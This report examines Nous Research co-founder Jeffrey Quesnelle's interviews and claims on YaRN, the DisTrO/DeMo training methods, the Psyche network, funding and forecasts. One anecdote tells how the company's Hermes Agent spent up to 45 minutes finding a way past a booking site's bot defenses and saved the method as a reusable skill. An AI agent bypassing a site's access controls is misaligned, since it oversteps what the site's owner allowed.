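# Jeffrey Quesnelle's Interviews and Talks on Open, Decentralized AI

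## Who Jeffrey Quesnelle is and where he has spoken

Jeffrey Quesnelle is a software engineer and a co-founder of Nous Research, a US company that makes open AI models and the tools to train and run them. In podcast interviews since 2024, he has argued that people with spare computers in many places can work together to train a model that competes with those of the largest companies. Nous aims to do this with DisTrO, a family of methods that reduce the data the computers must exchange, and Psyche, a network that coordinates the computers through the Solana blockchain. He has also argued that a model should take its values and manner from the person using it rather than its maker, an idea he calls neutral alignment.

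A few technical terms come up throughout. AI companies train large models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Quesnelle tends to use the H100, an expensive Nvidia data-center GPU, as his unit of computing power. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, costs much less, and changes how the model behaves.

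A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters. It is fully open only if its makers also publish the data, code and method. The difference matters for Hermes, Nous's series of models. Quesnelle says in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 841 transcript* (2025) that Nous publishes the data and training method behind Hermes. But by his account Hermes 2 through 4 started from Meta's Llama, and Meta released Llama's weights without its training data.

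In distributed training, one organization trains a model across several sites it controls. Decentralized training uses machines that belong to many independent contributors. Quesnelle tends to call both "distributed", which can mislead because coordinating a few rented data centers is much easier than coordinating machines owned by strangers.

### From cars to crypto to Nous

Quesnelle spent most of his career working on cars. He has a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics from Oakland University and a master's in computer science from the University of Michigan-Dearborn, according to his website. At Intrepid Control Systems, which makes tools for testing vehicles' electronic networks, he was lead architect of Vehicle Spy, a program engineers use to develop and debug those networks. He also worked with carmakers on cybersecurity standards and regularly presented at the Car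 Hacking Village at DEF CON, a hacker conference, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography.

Quesnelle also worked on cryptocurrency. His master's thesis was on the anonymity of Zcash, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom, and in 2017 he wrote a paper on whether an outsider can link Zcash transactions to one another. 茄子 (2026) reported in *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿* that he was later lead engineer at Eden Network, a blockchain infrastructure company. He told TWiT that fiction drew him to AI. He was a good coder but a "terrible writer", and he wanted a machine that would help him express himself.

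Schwartz (2025) writes in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* that Nous began in 2022, when volunteers who had met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter started tinkering with other people's models. Quesnelle says that after ChatGPT came out, open-source AI was so far behind that the gap felt almost insurmountable, and "some homies on the discord" set out to see whether they could at least replicate what OpenAI had. Researchers with jobs at AI companies moonlighted in the group. It became a company in 2023, with Quesnelle, Karan Malhotra, Ryan Teknium and Shivani Mitra as co-founders. It has stayed small, with 20-odd staff in April 2025 according to Schwartz and about 30 that October according to Quesnelle.

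The early Hermes models depended on Meta continuing to give Llama away. In *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha, 2024), Quesnelle calls the possibility that Meta would stop "an actual existential threat" and says this is why Nous began work on DisTrO.

Nous Research's first funding came from crypto investors. CypherHunter's *Nous Research raised $5.2 million in a Seed funding round*, an entry in a crypto fundraising database, dates that round to January 2024. Schwartz puts the total seed funding at around $20 million. In April 2025 Nous raised $50 million more, almost all of it from Paradigm, a crypto venture firm. A person familiar with that deal told Schwartz that it gave Nous a "token valuation" of $1 billion. That figure is a price for crypto tokens that Nous had not yet decided whether to issue, so it is not directly comparable to an ordinary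 company valuation.

The next round was larger, and its backers were less tied to crypto. In July 2026, Nous was in talks to raise at least $75 million in a round led by Robot Ventures, according to The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026). By October, Nous had raised $90 million from investors including Nvidia, Microsoft's venture fund M12, Samsung and Union Square Ventures, according to Dina's *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (2026). Nous Research's *Nous Blog* gives the same figure. The Wall Street Journal reported a valuation of $1.5 billion, but Nous did not give one.

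Descriptions of Quesnelle's job differ, and the simplest explanation is that the job changed. Leo Laporte, the host of Intelligent Machines, introduced him as chief executive in October 2025, and the description of Real Vision's *AI Is Inevitable. But Can It Be Better?* (2026), from January 8, still listed him as "co-founder and CEO". A few months later Daniel Whitenack of Practical AI introduced him as co-founder and CTO, the title on Quesnelle's website and the one 茄子 used in July. By October Dillon Rolnick was chief executive. So Quesnelle was CEO until at least early January 2026 and CTO by mid-July. Nous does not seem to have announced the handover.

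### The hundredfold claim

On TWiT, Quesnelle credited Nous's rise partly to an early breakthrough that let models take in more text at once. ChatGPT began with a limit of 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Quesnelle said that Nous's technique extended that "by like a factor of 100", that all the labs adopted it immediately, and that basically every model now uses it.

The technique is YaRN, which Quesnelle published with Bowen Peng and two others and presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. It addresses a weakness in how models like Llama track a token's position. These models rotate pairs of internal numbers, some quickly and some slowly, through an angle that grows with each position. A model trained on 4,000 positions has not been trained on the angles for position 50,000, so its output becomes incoherent there.

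The crude repair is to slow every rotation by the same factor *s*, the ratio of the new length to the old. All the new positions then fit inside the familiar range of angles, but the fast rotations, which help the model tell neighboring words apart, become too fine to read. YaRN treats rotations according to their speed. If θ is the angle a pair turns through at each step, YaRN replaces it with

(1 − γ) · θ/*s* + γ · θ

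where γ is 0 for pairs too slow to complete one turn within the original window, 1 for pairs that complete many turns, and something in between for the rest. The slow pairs stretch fully and the fast ones stay as they were. YaRN also sharpens the model's attention slightly as *s* grows, and a short spell of fine-tuning lets the model adjust.

SourcePulse's *Jeffrey Quesnelle* summarizes the YaRN code and lists versions of Llama 2 with context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Llama 2 started at about 4,000, so the extension is between eight and 32 times. A hundredfold increase would mean about 400,000 tokens, but in the same answer Quesnelle speaks of getting to 100,000, which is 25 times the starting point. His "hundredfold" looks like a loose description of a real and large improvement.

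The claim about adoption is harder to settle. Schwartz reported that Meta and DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, have cited Nous's papers on the subject. Citing a paper doesn't mean using its method, but DeepSeek did use YaRN to extend its V3 model's context window from 4,000 tokens to 128,000. "Every model" is still too strong. Google extended the window of its open-weight Gemma 3 with a simpler form of interpolation, and the makers of closed models mostly don't publish how they extend theirs. YaRN also can't be how the field first reached 100,000 tokens, because Anthropic offered a Claude model with a window that size in May 2023, before the YaRN paper came out that August. Still, YaRN is one of the standard ways to lengthen an open model's window, a considerable achievement for a group of volunteers.

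### The interviews

Public pages confirm Quesnelle as a guest in five interviews. The second in the table, Into the Bytecode, is also called the Sina Habibian Podcast, after its host. The interview's date comes from Metacast's *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind* (2025).

| Date | Program and host | Audience | Main subject | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
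| September 27, 2024 | AI + a16z, Anjney Midha (with Bowen Peng) | Founders, engineers, investors | DisTrO and why Nous began it | One excerpt, from Peng and colleagues |
| March 18, 2025 | Into the Bytecode, Sina Habibian | Technical listeners | Mathematics of distributed training; the human mind and AI | Chapter list, from Sina Habibian Podcast |
| October 15, 2025 | Intelligent Machines 841, Leo Laporte, Paris Martineau and Jeff Jarvis | General technology audience | Neutral alignment, Psyche, open source, faith | Machine-made transcript, from TWiT |
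| January 8, 2026 | The Journey Man, Raoul Pal | Investors, many in crypto | Keeping AI out of the hands of a few companies and states | Short description, from Real Vision |
| About May 2026 | Practical AI, Daniel Whitenack and Chris Benson | Developers and business people | Hermes Agent | Transcript, from Practical AI |

The Journey Man interview is almost certainly the same conversation as Real Vision's *AI as the New Printing Press*, since their descriptions match word for word apart from the advertising. A sixth interview is likely but unconfirmed. Episode 874 of TWiT's Intelligent Machines, dated June 10, 2026, partly covered Hermes Agent and Nous, but the episode's page, TWiT's *Google Knows I Love the Pepper Cannon* (2026), lists no guest.

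This record is sparse and probably incomplete. It starts in September 2024, more than a year after Nous became a company, and earlier interviews may well exist. There is even less on his talks. Nous holds an annual gathering with an evening of talks, and the 2025 one in San Francisco drew 705 people, but the invitation, Nous Research's *NousCon*, doesn't list the speakers.

Only two of the five interviews have anything close to a full text, and both texts contain errors. TWiT warns that its transcript is AI-generated and may not be word for word. The transcript calls Laporte's guest "Jeffrey Cannell" and the company "NOOS Research". When Laporte reads out the size of the pool of money that people have put into Psyche, it has "half of 500 million" and, moments later, "half a million". In the Practical AI text, DeepSeek becomes "deep sea" and Teknium becomes "Technium". Errors like these leave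 the gist of a long answer intact but may change a single figure, so any figure that matters needs a second source.

The hosts were friendly. Quesnelle told Laporte that when he was 11, Laporte had read his question on television, and that it had been the greatest moment of his life. Jarvis said "I'm in the congregation shouting, amen" in response to Quesnelle's answer about the dangers of AI.

It is less clear whether any host had money in Nous. The a16z podcast belongs to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and carries the firm's standard notice about investments. Sina Habibian Podcast includes a warning that host and guests "may hold positions in the projects discussed". Neither notice discloses a stake in Nous, and Schwartz, Dina and CypherHunter name no host or host's firm among the investors, though their lists are partial. Whitenack has a different commercial interest. He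 runs Prediction Guard, which sells security controls for AI agents, and he advertised it mid-interview, with Hermes Agent as one of his examples.

### From training networks to Hermes Agent

Quesnelle's main subject changed from distributed training to Hermes Agent in 2026. In October 2025, he told TWiT that Nous was putting the money it had raised into infrastructure for training models on idle GPUs around the world. A few months later, on Practical AI, he spoke of that work in the past tense, saying Nous had spent a while looking at distributed training "and whether that was a viable path" and had put out some interesting research. He spent most of that conversation on Hermes Agent.

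Hermes Agent is a harness, the software around a model that lets it run code, browse the web and remember earlier work. Quesnelle compares the model to a brain and the harness to a body. Nous built the agent to automate some of its research because it reasoned that skilled researchers were as scarce as GPUs and that a small lab could afford neither. Nous released the code in February 2026.

He is proudest of the agent's ability to write down what it has learned. He once asked it to book a restaurant in Las Vegas while he was on a plane, and it took 30 to 45 minutes to find a way past the booking site's bot defenses. It then saved the method as a "skill", so the next day it could book another table right away.

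Nous Research's focus shifted along with his. An earlier version of its home page featured language models and infrastructure for "distributed, unbiased training" most prominently; a later one leads with Hermes Agent. By October 2026 people had cloned the agent's code more than 24 million times by Nous's count, and the new $90 million was for a business version of it, Dina reported. On Practical AI, Quesnelle presented all this as continuity. He said the aim had always been to keep AI open and get it to as many people as possible, and only the "delivery mechanism" had been in doubt. Nous Research still lists Psyche among its products, but Quesnelle gave his fullest explanations of how it works, and made his boldest claims for it, before the agent became the company's main focus.

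## How Quesnelle explains training a model over the internet

Quesnelle starts with how programmers write training code. They write it as if for a single GPU, and software underneath spreads the work over thousands. For that to work, he told Habibian in March 2025, the GPUs have to act "almost like one big GPU". So data centers fill up with identical chips and join them with very fast, expensive cabling such as InfiniBand. The internet is far slower, and its speed varies from one link to the next. (A full transcript of the interview, under the title Metacast lists, makes it the third with a near-complete text. It has its own errors: DeMo becomes "MoE" and DisTrO becomes "DRRO".)

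In the simplest arrangement, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. It then computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how to change that parameter to reduce the model's errors. The GPUs average their gradients before updating their copies, so the copies stay identical. For a model with a billion parameters, each GPU must share a billion numbers at every step, for tens of thousands of steps.

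Nous wanted to know whether the GPUs had to share all of this, or whether the sharing was "just an artifact of how the tooling was built". Finding out took about a year. Quesnelle credits the original idea to Bowen Peng, now Nous's chief scientist, who had worked in signal processing.

### Books and a bungee cord

The September 2024 a16z interview illustrates how a model can be trained over the internet, but the explanation could be either Quesnelle's or Peng's. The written version comes from Video Highlight's *The Quest for Community-Trained Open Source AI Models*, a machine-made summary that doesn't separate the two men's words.

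Each GPU trains on different data, as if it had been given a different book, so the copies of the model become different. Each GPU then sends the others the most significant things it learned and continues training, without merging the copies. A message is about 1 MB, too small to make two 2 GB models identical again, but in testing the copies drifted apart only within bounds, as if a bungee cord tied each GPU to the rest.

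### The algorithm

The published method is DeMo, short for Decoupled Momentum Optimization. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, build it on momentum, a running total of recent gradients that optimizers use to smooth out the noise in any one batch of text. Normally all GPUs share the same momentum. In DeMo each worker (a GPU, or a group of GPUs acting together) keeps its own. A training step goes like this:

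1. Worker *i* computes its gradient *Gᵢ* and adds it to its momentum: *Mᵢ* ← β*Mᵢ* + *Gᵢ*. The constant β, usually 0.999 in the experiments, sets how slowly old gradients fade.
2. It cuts *Mᵢ* into chunks, typically 64 by 64 numbers, and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), the calculation behind JPEG images. This rewrites a chunk's 4,096 numbers as the strengths of 4,096 wave patterns, with no loss of information.
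3. It keeps only the *k* strongest patterns in each chunk: *Qᵢ* = top-*k*(DCT(*Mᵢ*)).
4. It subtracts some or all of what it is about to send from its own momentum: *Mᵢ* ← *Mᵢ* − α · IDCT(*Qᵢ*), where IDCT is the reverse transform and α is at most 1.
5. The workers exchange their *Qᵢ*, average them and reverse the transform: *M*\* = IDCT(average of all *Qᵢ*).
6. Every worker makes the same change to the parameters *X*: *X* ← *X* − η(sign(*M*\*) + λ*X*). Here η is the step size and λ is a slight pull toward zero. Taking the sign means that only the direction of each change counts.

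The fourth step lets weaker patterns build up in each worker's momentum until they are strong enough to send. Quesnelle told Habibian that these slower signals eventually "bubble up". So the GPUs delay most of the lesser lessons rather than discard them, which the book analogy leaves out. Without this step, each worker keeps sending the same few strong patterns, and training suffers.

The book is a fair comparison. In the main DeMo tests, each GPU read about 65,000 tokens per step, roughly the length of a short novel. The bungee cord is more misleading. DeMo's workers all apply the same update to the same parameters, so their models don't drift apart. Only the workers' momentum differs, since it holds what each has learned but not yet shared. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, models trained with Nous's later software do vary slightly between machines, but so little that they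 can be treated as the same.

Quesnelle also compares the method to JPEG, telling Habibian that it is "literally the same math". The transform is the same, but JPEG works because neighboring points in a photograph tend to have similar colors, which lets a few smooth waves describe most of the image. Compressing gradients doesn't seem to depend on a similar structure. When Peng and colleagues replaced the cosine transform with random ones, training went slightly better, but they kept the cosine version because it took less computation. Skipping the transform was clearly worse. The most likely explanation is that training works better when each transmitted number changes many parameters a little instead of one parameter a lot. Quesnelle said of the patterns that "we don't really know" what they mean, and that what they represent inside the model is "anyone's guess".

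The case for DeMo rests on its experiments. The DeMo paper proves that the method converges, but the proof's stated rate requires β to shrink toward zero as training gets longer, while the experiments worked best with β close to 1.

### The measured savings

Nous announced results before it published the algorithm. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) describes two training runs of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, each using 105 billion tokens and 32 H100s. One run used AdamW, a standard optimizer, with full sharing, and the other used a DisTrO version of AdamW. DisTrO cut the data each GPU received per step from 74.4 GB to 86.8 MB, a factor of 857. The DisTrO model finished with a slightly lower error and scored higher on five of six benchmarks, but it took 19.8 hours to train, compared with 17.1 for the standard AdamW model.

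A 100-megabit home connection moves 12.5 MB a second, so downloading 74.4 GB takes about 99 minutes and downloading 86.8 MB takes about seven seconds. Over the run's 25,000 steps, the downloads would take nearly five years in total at the larger size and two days at the smaller.

But 74.4 GB is an inflated baseline. It equals 31 copies of a 2.4 GB gradient, as if each GPU downloaded a full copy from every other GPU. Standard software adds the gradients together along the way, so each GPU receives only about 4.7 GB. DisTrO reduces that about 54-fold, cutting the home download from around six minutes to seven seconds, which is still enough to make an otherwise impractical run feasible, though slow.

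The seven-second figure was calculated, not measured on home connections. The calculation assumes a server collects each machine's 2.8 MB message and passes it on to the others. Without a server, each machine must upload its message 31 times, which takes more than a minute on a 10-megabit upload line. The H100s in the experiment averaged under three seconds a step, so even a seven-second wait at each step would more than triple the length of the run.

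The DeMo tests came next, with models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens using 64 H100s.

| Source of figure | Full sharing, per GPU per step | Compressed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisTrO report, 1.2 billion parameters | 74.4 GB received | 86.8 MB received | 857× |
| DeMo, 300 million parameters, *k* = 8 | 636.9 MB sent | 7.49 MB sent | 85× |
| DeMo, 1 billion parameters, *k* = 8 | 2,416.6 MB sent | 27.58 MB sent | 88× |
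| Quesnelle on TWiT, October 2025 | "three terabytes" | "30 megabytes" | 100,000× |

Keeping eight numbers out of 4,096 cuts the count by a factor of 512, but the amount of data shrinks by less because a worker must also send each number's position. The DeMo figures work out at about 12 bytes per number sent, compared with two in an ordinary gradient. At this setting both DeMo models matched or beat the AdamW models on all three benchmarks.

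Quesnelle's figures on TWiT appear to contain a unit error. His final figure of 30 megabytes is very close to the result for the billion-parameter model, but that model's starting point was 2.4 gigabytes, while his was in terabytes. His starting figure would be about right in gigabytes. He had just been describing connections of 3.2 terabits a second, so he or the transcription software may have repeated "tera" by mistake.

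Nous's written claims have also exceeded its measurements. The DisTrO report's abstract gives a reduction of "four to five orders of magnitude", or 10,000 to 100,000 times, but the run it describes achieved just under 1,000 times. The report does mention preliminary tests with reductions of 1,000 to 3,000 times in pre-training and up to 10,000 times in fine-tuning. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* gives 1,000 to 10,000 times for "every step of a training run". With a later improvement, Psyche can send only whether each pattern is positive or negative, without its strength, which shrinks the messages by a further factor of more than three.

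### Doubts about baselines and scale

People found such dramatic results hard to believe, and Quesnelle and Midha discussed two possible objections. The AdamW run might have been poor, which would make DisTrO look good by comparison, or the method might work on small models but fail on large ones.

According to Video Highlight, the reply to the first point is that the team started its pre-training tests over in a framework from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes enough detail for others to repeat its training runs exactly. In all, the team implemented the test three times in different frameworks and got consistent results. The published record, though limited, is consistent with this account. The DisTrO report used a framework called Nanotron, and the DeMo paper used the Allen Institute's OLMo.

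This answers the charge of a botched baseline, but an optimizer can run correctly and still be badly tuned. The current version of the DeMo paper includes a fairer test. Peng and colleagues searched widely for the best AdamW settings on a 300-million-parameter model, and with those settings AdamW beat DeMo over the same number of updates. The critics were therefore partly right, since at least some of DeMo's apparent advantage came from comparing it with an AdamW that could have been tuned better. DeMo still reduces traffic, which matters far more for training over the internet than a small loss in quality.

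The same paper compares DeMo with other ways to save bandwidth. The best known is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind, in which each worker trains alone for many steps before the workers synchronize. DeMo did better than DiLoCo at similar levels of compression. It also did slightly better than PowerSGD, another compression method. DeMo's inventors ran these tests, again using the 300-million-parameter model.

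In 2025, Mogens Henrik From and colleagues in Denmark extended DeMo to models too large for one GPU and reported results similar to AdamW's with much less traffic between machines. Their work is more an independent test of the principle than a repeat of Nous's runs, and it doesn't confirm the 857-fold figure.

Midha was told that DisTrO's lead over AdamW grew with model size, and that Nous lacked the 10,000 H100s it would need to go much further. A month earlier, the team had written in the DisTrO report that it did not yet know how the saving would change in larger models. Nous has since trained larger models, and Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents its first run on the network as proof that training over internet bandwidth works at "significant parameter and dataset sizes".

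The number of participants may limit training over the internet more than the size of the model does. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that DisTrO, if it worked as advertised, could let thousands of home users train a model together, much as SETI@home used volunteers' computers to search for alien signals. But each worker has to download what all the others send. With 1,000 workers and the DisTrO report's 2.8 MB messages, each would download 2.8 GB per step, which would take nearly four minutes on a 100-megabit line. The DeMo paper acknowledges the problem and says the method is mainly for "a small number of geographically distributed compute centers".

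Memory is another obstacle for home users. Quesnelle told Habibian that each node must still hold the entire model. For models with hundreds of billions of parameters, he said, a "node" might be two of Nvidia's multi-GPU servers wired together, so "there's still a place for fast interconnects".

### How Psyche organizes the machines

DisTrO determines what the machines send one another, while Psyche determines which machines take part and what each one does. Psyche's central piece is the coordinator, a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain, in this case Solana). The coordinator keeps the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next, and supplies the random numbers used to assign training data to participants. The participants' GPUs do the training and send their results directly to one another.

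A training run is divided into epochs of, for example, 500 steps. Machines join at the start of an epoch by downloading the current model, either from the model-sharing site Hugging Face or from other participants. Training begins once enough of them are ready. At each step, randomly chosen witnesses report which machines' results have arrived. They use Bloom filters, compact records that occasionally show a result as received when it wasn't. At the end of the epoch, some machines save a copy of the model, and anyone can leave. Nous Research designed it this way so that owners could withdraw their GPUs at short notice when better-paid work came along.

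If a machine drops out mid-epoch, the others detect that its results have stopped and alert the coordinator. After enough alerts, the coordinator removes it, and other machines train on its remaining data. If too few machines remain, training pauses and resumes from a saved copy when others join, according to *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, an announcement by LambdaClass, the software company that helped build Psyche.

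Psyche also reduces the delay from slow connections by having each machine start its next step while the results of the last one are still arriving. The drawback is that each update takes effect a little late.

Catching participants who cheat is much harder than catching those who drop out, because the witnesses can confirm that a result arrived but not that it's correct. A second machine could redo the work, but two machines rarely get exactly the same answer even when both participants are honest, because rounding errors differ and each machine has a slightly different copy of the model. The check has to allow some difference to avoid punishing honest participants, but allowing too much would let an attacker steer the model a little at a time. Nous Research has tried combining several measures of similarity, but it calls a practical version "still an open problem".

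That is probably why Nous screened providers for the test network and admitted only those on an approved list. LambdaClass writes of people contributing idle gaming PCs, and Nous promises in its announcement that the network will eventually be open to anyone. An earlier test, of a 15-billion-parameter model, used GPUs from Oracle and four other providers of data-center computing. In this report's terms, those arrangements fall between distributed and decentralized training, because many organizations own the machines but one company decides whose machines to trust.

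### Why use a blockchain?

Laporte mentioned Quesnelle's background in crypto and asked about the connection with Solana. Quesnelle replied that the machines needed a way to agree on the state of the run without "a master computer that was controlling all of this training". A single controlling machine can fail, or someone can shut it down. He imagined a future in which every data center might need a license.

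His second reason was payment. Psyche might use a GPU in Canada or Mexico, and he considers crypto the best way to pay strangers across borders without an intermediary. He acknowledged that raising money was "a part of it too".

DisTrO doesn't need a blockchain, and neither reason for using one was strong while Nous controlled admission. Putting the coordinator on Solana removed one point of failure, but a regulator who wanted to stop a run could still go to Nous, which approved the participants. Nous also didn't need a special system to pay a short list of providers it had already vetted. The blockchain makes more sense for the open network Nous hopes to build, where nobody approves the participants, but Nous has to solve the cheating problem first.

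### Are half of all GPUs idle?

Psyche's economics depend on cheap, unused GPUs. Quesnelle told TWiT that "we know right now" that utilization at the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, is "only around 50%". He argued that customers have to reserve GPUs in advance and pay for them even if they don't use them, so Psyche could train models on the idle ones at a much lower price.

Quesnelle gave no source for his 50% utilization figure, and Nous mentions underused hardware in its descriptions of Psyche but doesn't say how much there is. It is plausible that GPUs sit idle, since a company that reserves enough for its busiest day will have spare ones on other days. But "utilization" can mean either the share of hours in which a GPU has work to do or the share of its theoretical top speed that it reaches while working. Meta reported about 40% on the second measure when it trained its largest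 Llama 3 model, even though those GPUs were fully occupied. If Quesnelle was using the second measure, his figure is little help in estimating how many GPUs Psyche could borrow.

Even GPUs that really are idle may not suit Psyche. They need enough memory to hold the model, and they have to stay free long enough to download it and do useful work. Their owners also have to accept less than another customer would pay. Psyche can therefore use only part of the idle supply, and Quesnelle's 50% figure for that supply remains unproven.

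## Forecasts about community-trained frontier models and what happened

Quesnelle's case for training over the internet began with a question he raised with Midha in September 2024: "What if we don't get Llama 4?" His reasoning, as Peng and colleagues give it, comes down to five premises:

1. Open-source developers depend on the large models that Meta gives away.
2. Meta might stop, and the closed companies would go on improving.
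3. Nous can't build a replacement in the usual way, because it doesn't have 20,000 H100s.
4. Nous does have a large community of people willing to lend their GPUs and pay for the electricity.
5. Only the internet connects those people, so any training method that needs faster links is useless to them.

Quesnelle concluded that if Nous could solve the communication problem, the community could build Llama 4 itself.

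The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Efficient communication lets scattered GPUs work together, but training a frontier model still takes enough GPUs, enough memory, and people who know how to do it. Quesnelle conceded the need for expertise on TWiT a year later. He said a hundred thousand people couldn't produce a model just by jumping at the same moment, and that the work still took "a team of experts", with the community supplying the computing power.

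### What Meta did

Meta released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025, so the event Quesnelle feared didn't happen, but the model was a disappointment. In a Practical AI interview released on May 21, 2026 (*Hermes Agent*, 2026), he said Meta had spent $200 million to $400 million on "essentially a paperweight", and that this first failure made people question the motives for releasing open models. Nous's own choices match his low opinion. Nous released Hermes 4 in August 2025, four months after Llama 4, but Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* shows that the largest version used the older Llama 3.1 405B.

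His worry about Meta's intentions was better founded. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganized AI lab, without downloadable weights.

Other companies took Meta's place, so open developers weren't left "dead in the water", as Quesnelle had feared they would be. Nous Research has since built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and on a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It rated the ByteDance model above the Llama series in reasoning and tool use. But Nous still relied on another company's willingness to give models away, a position Quesnelle had called "standing on a house of cards".

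### DeepSeek and openness in China

Quesnelle was delighted when DeepSeek released its models, mainly because the company explained how it made them. He told TWiT that each breakthrough in its paper was worth its weight in gold. DeepSeek published its weights and methods but not its training data, so its models are open-weight rather than fully open.

He also admired what DeepSeek did with limited hardware, comparing it to the Apollo 13 crew's improvised repairs. He said DeepSeek's engineers had found undocumented instructions in Nvidia's chips for moving data. This is essentially right, though the clearest evidence came later, when DeepSeek released a communication library and stated in its documentation that the library uses an instruction missing from Nvidia's manual.

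Quesnelle found it "very troubling and puzzling" that so much open research came from China. In October 2025 he blamed American business culture, which he called a "crab bucket" where everyone pulls everyone else down, while Chinese labs happily adopted one another's ideas. By May 2026 he had a more commercial explanation. He told Practical AI that Chinese companies had learned that an open model could get them into the press and the top tier, and that they would "figure out the money stuff later". This explains more but is less comforting, because a company that opens its models to get noticed has less reason to do so once it is well known.

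Quesnelle added that open models were now coming "exclusively" from China, which was an exaggeration, since OpenAI had released open weights in August 2025 and Google and Nvidia were releasing them too. But as of December 2026, the strongest open-weight models are still Chinese.

### Could volunteers replace 20,000 H100s?

Quesnelle's figure of 20,000 H100s was reasonable for 2024, since Meta had used up to 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B. Matching 20,000 H100s with gaming hardware would be hard, because an RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming GPU at the time, does training arithmetic at roughly a sixth of an H100's speed. The community would need about 120,000 RTX 4090s running around the clock.

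Memory is a worse problem, since each node has to hold the whole model. At two bytes per parameter, a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 GB, and a 4090 holds 24 GB. Storing one copy would take 34 of these cards, before counting the extra memory that training needs. The cards would then have to pass intermediate results to one another throughout each step, and DisTrO doesn't compress that traffic. According to Video Highlight, the speakers in the a16z conversation acknowledged that large models are hard to split up but treated this as a solvable engineering problem.

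Quesnelle told TWiT that people in the community had put "seed money" into a pool for Psyche's training runs, apparently half a million dollars. At $2 an hour to rent an H100, that would buy 250,000 hours, or about half a day on 20,000 H100s. Meta used around 31 million H100-hours to train its 405-billion-parameter model.

In 2024, Quesnelle talked mainly about a community of willing volunteers. By October 2025, he was describing idle GPUs in data centers, so the contributors he had in mind were now largely companies with spare capacity.

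DeepSeek had meanwhile weakened the premise that a strong model needs 20,000 H100s. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, made for export to China. The run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, an eleventh of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, and V3 beat that model on most benchmarks. This meant that a modest data center could train the kind of model Quesnelle had wanted a community to train.

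### The runs so far

A standard way to compare training runs is to estimate the total number of arithmetic operations as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four when it learns from the error. (For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those count.)

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Who supplied the GPUs | Finished? | Operations |
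|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect, late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | About 30 contributors | Yes | 6 × 10²² |
| Nous's first large DisTrO run, December 2024 | 15 billion | About 100 billion | Oracle and four other data-center providers | Yes | 9 × 10²¹ |
| Consilience, Nous, from May 2025 | 40 billion | 20 trillion planned | Providers Nous had approved | Almost certainly not | 4.8 × 10²⁴ if completed |
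| Hermes 4.3, Nous, late 2025 | 36 billion | Post-training only | Machines on Psyche | Yes | A small fraction of pre-training |
| Covenant-72B, Templar, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 participants | Yes | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| For comparison: Llama 3.1 405B, Meta, 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | Meta | Yes | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

At its planned length, Consilience would have used more computation than DeepSeek V3, whose training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Some months after the launch, Nous Research announced that it was moving "from provability to performance" and would train several models in parallel instead. It called Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run ever in both parameters and data, but gave no token count.

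If Nous was counting tokens already used, not tokens planned, Consilience must have trained on more than 1 trillion tokens to beat INTELLECT-1 on data. Reaching 20 trillion in four months would have taken more than 1,000 H100s running continuously. Nous would surely have announced that, so the run most likely stopped far short of 20 trillion. Nous's record claim also holds only for training over ordinary internet connections, since Google had trained a much larger model across several of its own data centers in 2023.

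Nous Research finished Hermes 4.3, the version of Hermes 4 built on ByteDance's model. Nous describes it as roughly equal to the 70-billion-parameter Hermes 4 at half the size, and "post-trained entirely on the Psyche network". Nous reported training it twice, once on Psyche and once conventionally, and getting better results from Psyche. That is good evidence that the network works for real products, but ByteDance had already done the expensive part, pre-training the model on 12 trillion tokens.

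Covenant-72B came closest to what Quesnelle had described. When it was released, it was the largest model that independent contributors had pre-trained over the internet. Templar, the project that trained it, pays participants in crypto tokens. It let anyone join and scored each contribution before using it, so it went further than Nous in addressing cheating. But each participant ran eight Nvidia B200s, data-center GPUs more powerful than the H100, rather than home hardware.

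Even Covenant-72B was trained with only about an eightieth of the computation used for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. It also found that decentralized runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. It's doubtful that they will, because growing from a few dozen servers to a few thousand is much easier than growing from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands.

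### Four predictions

**A community model to match the largest Llama.** In September 2024, either Quesnelle or Peng suggested that a community could train a model comparable to the largest Llama and could manage a 7-billion-parameter model right away. The exact wording is lost, and Video Highlight's paraphrase calls the larger model "Llama 345b", presumably the 405B. The forecast about the smaller model came true within about two months, when Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1. No community model has yet matched the largest Llama in size or computation. In quality, Covenant-72B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, Meta's largest model of 2023 and a generation behind the Llama the speaker had in mind.

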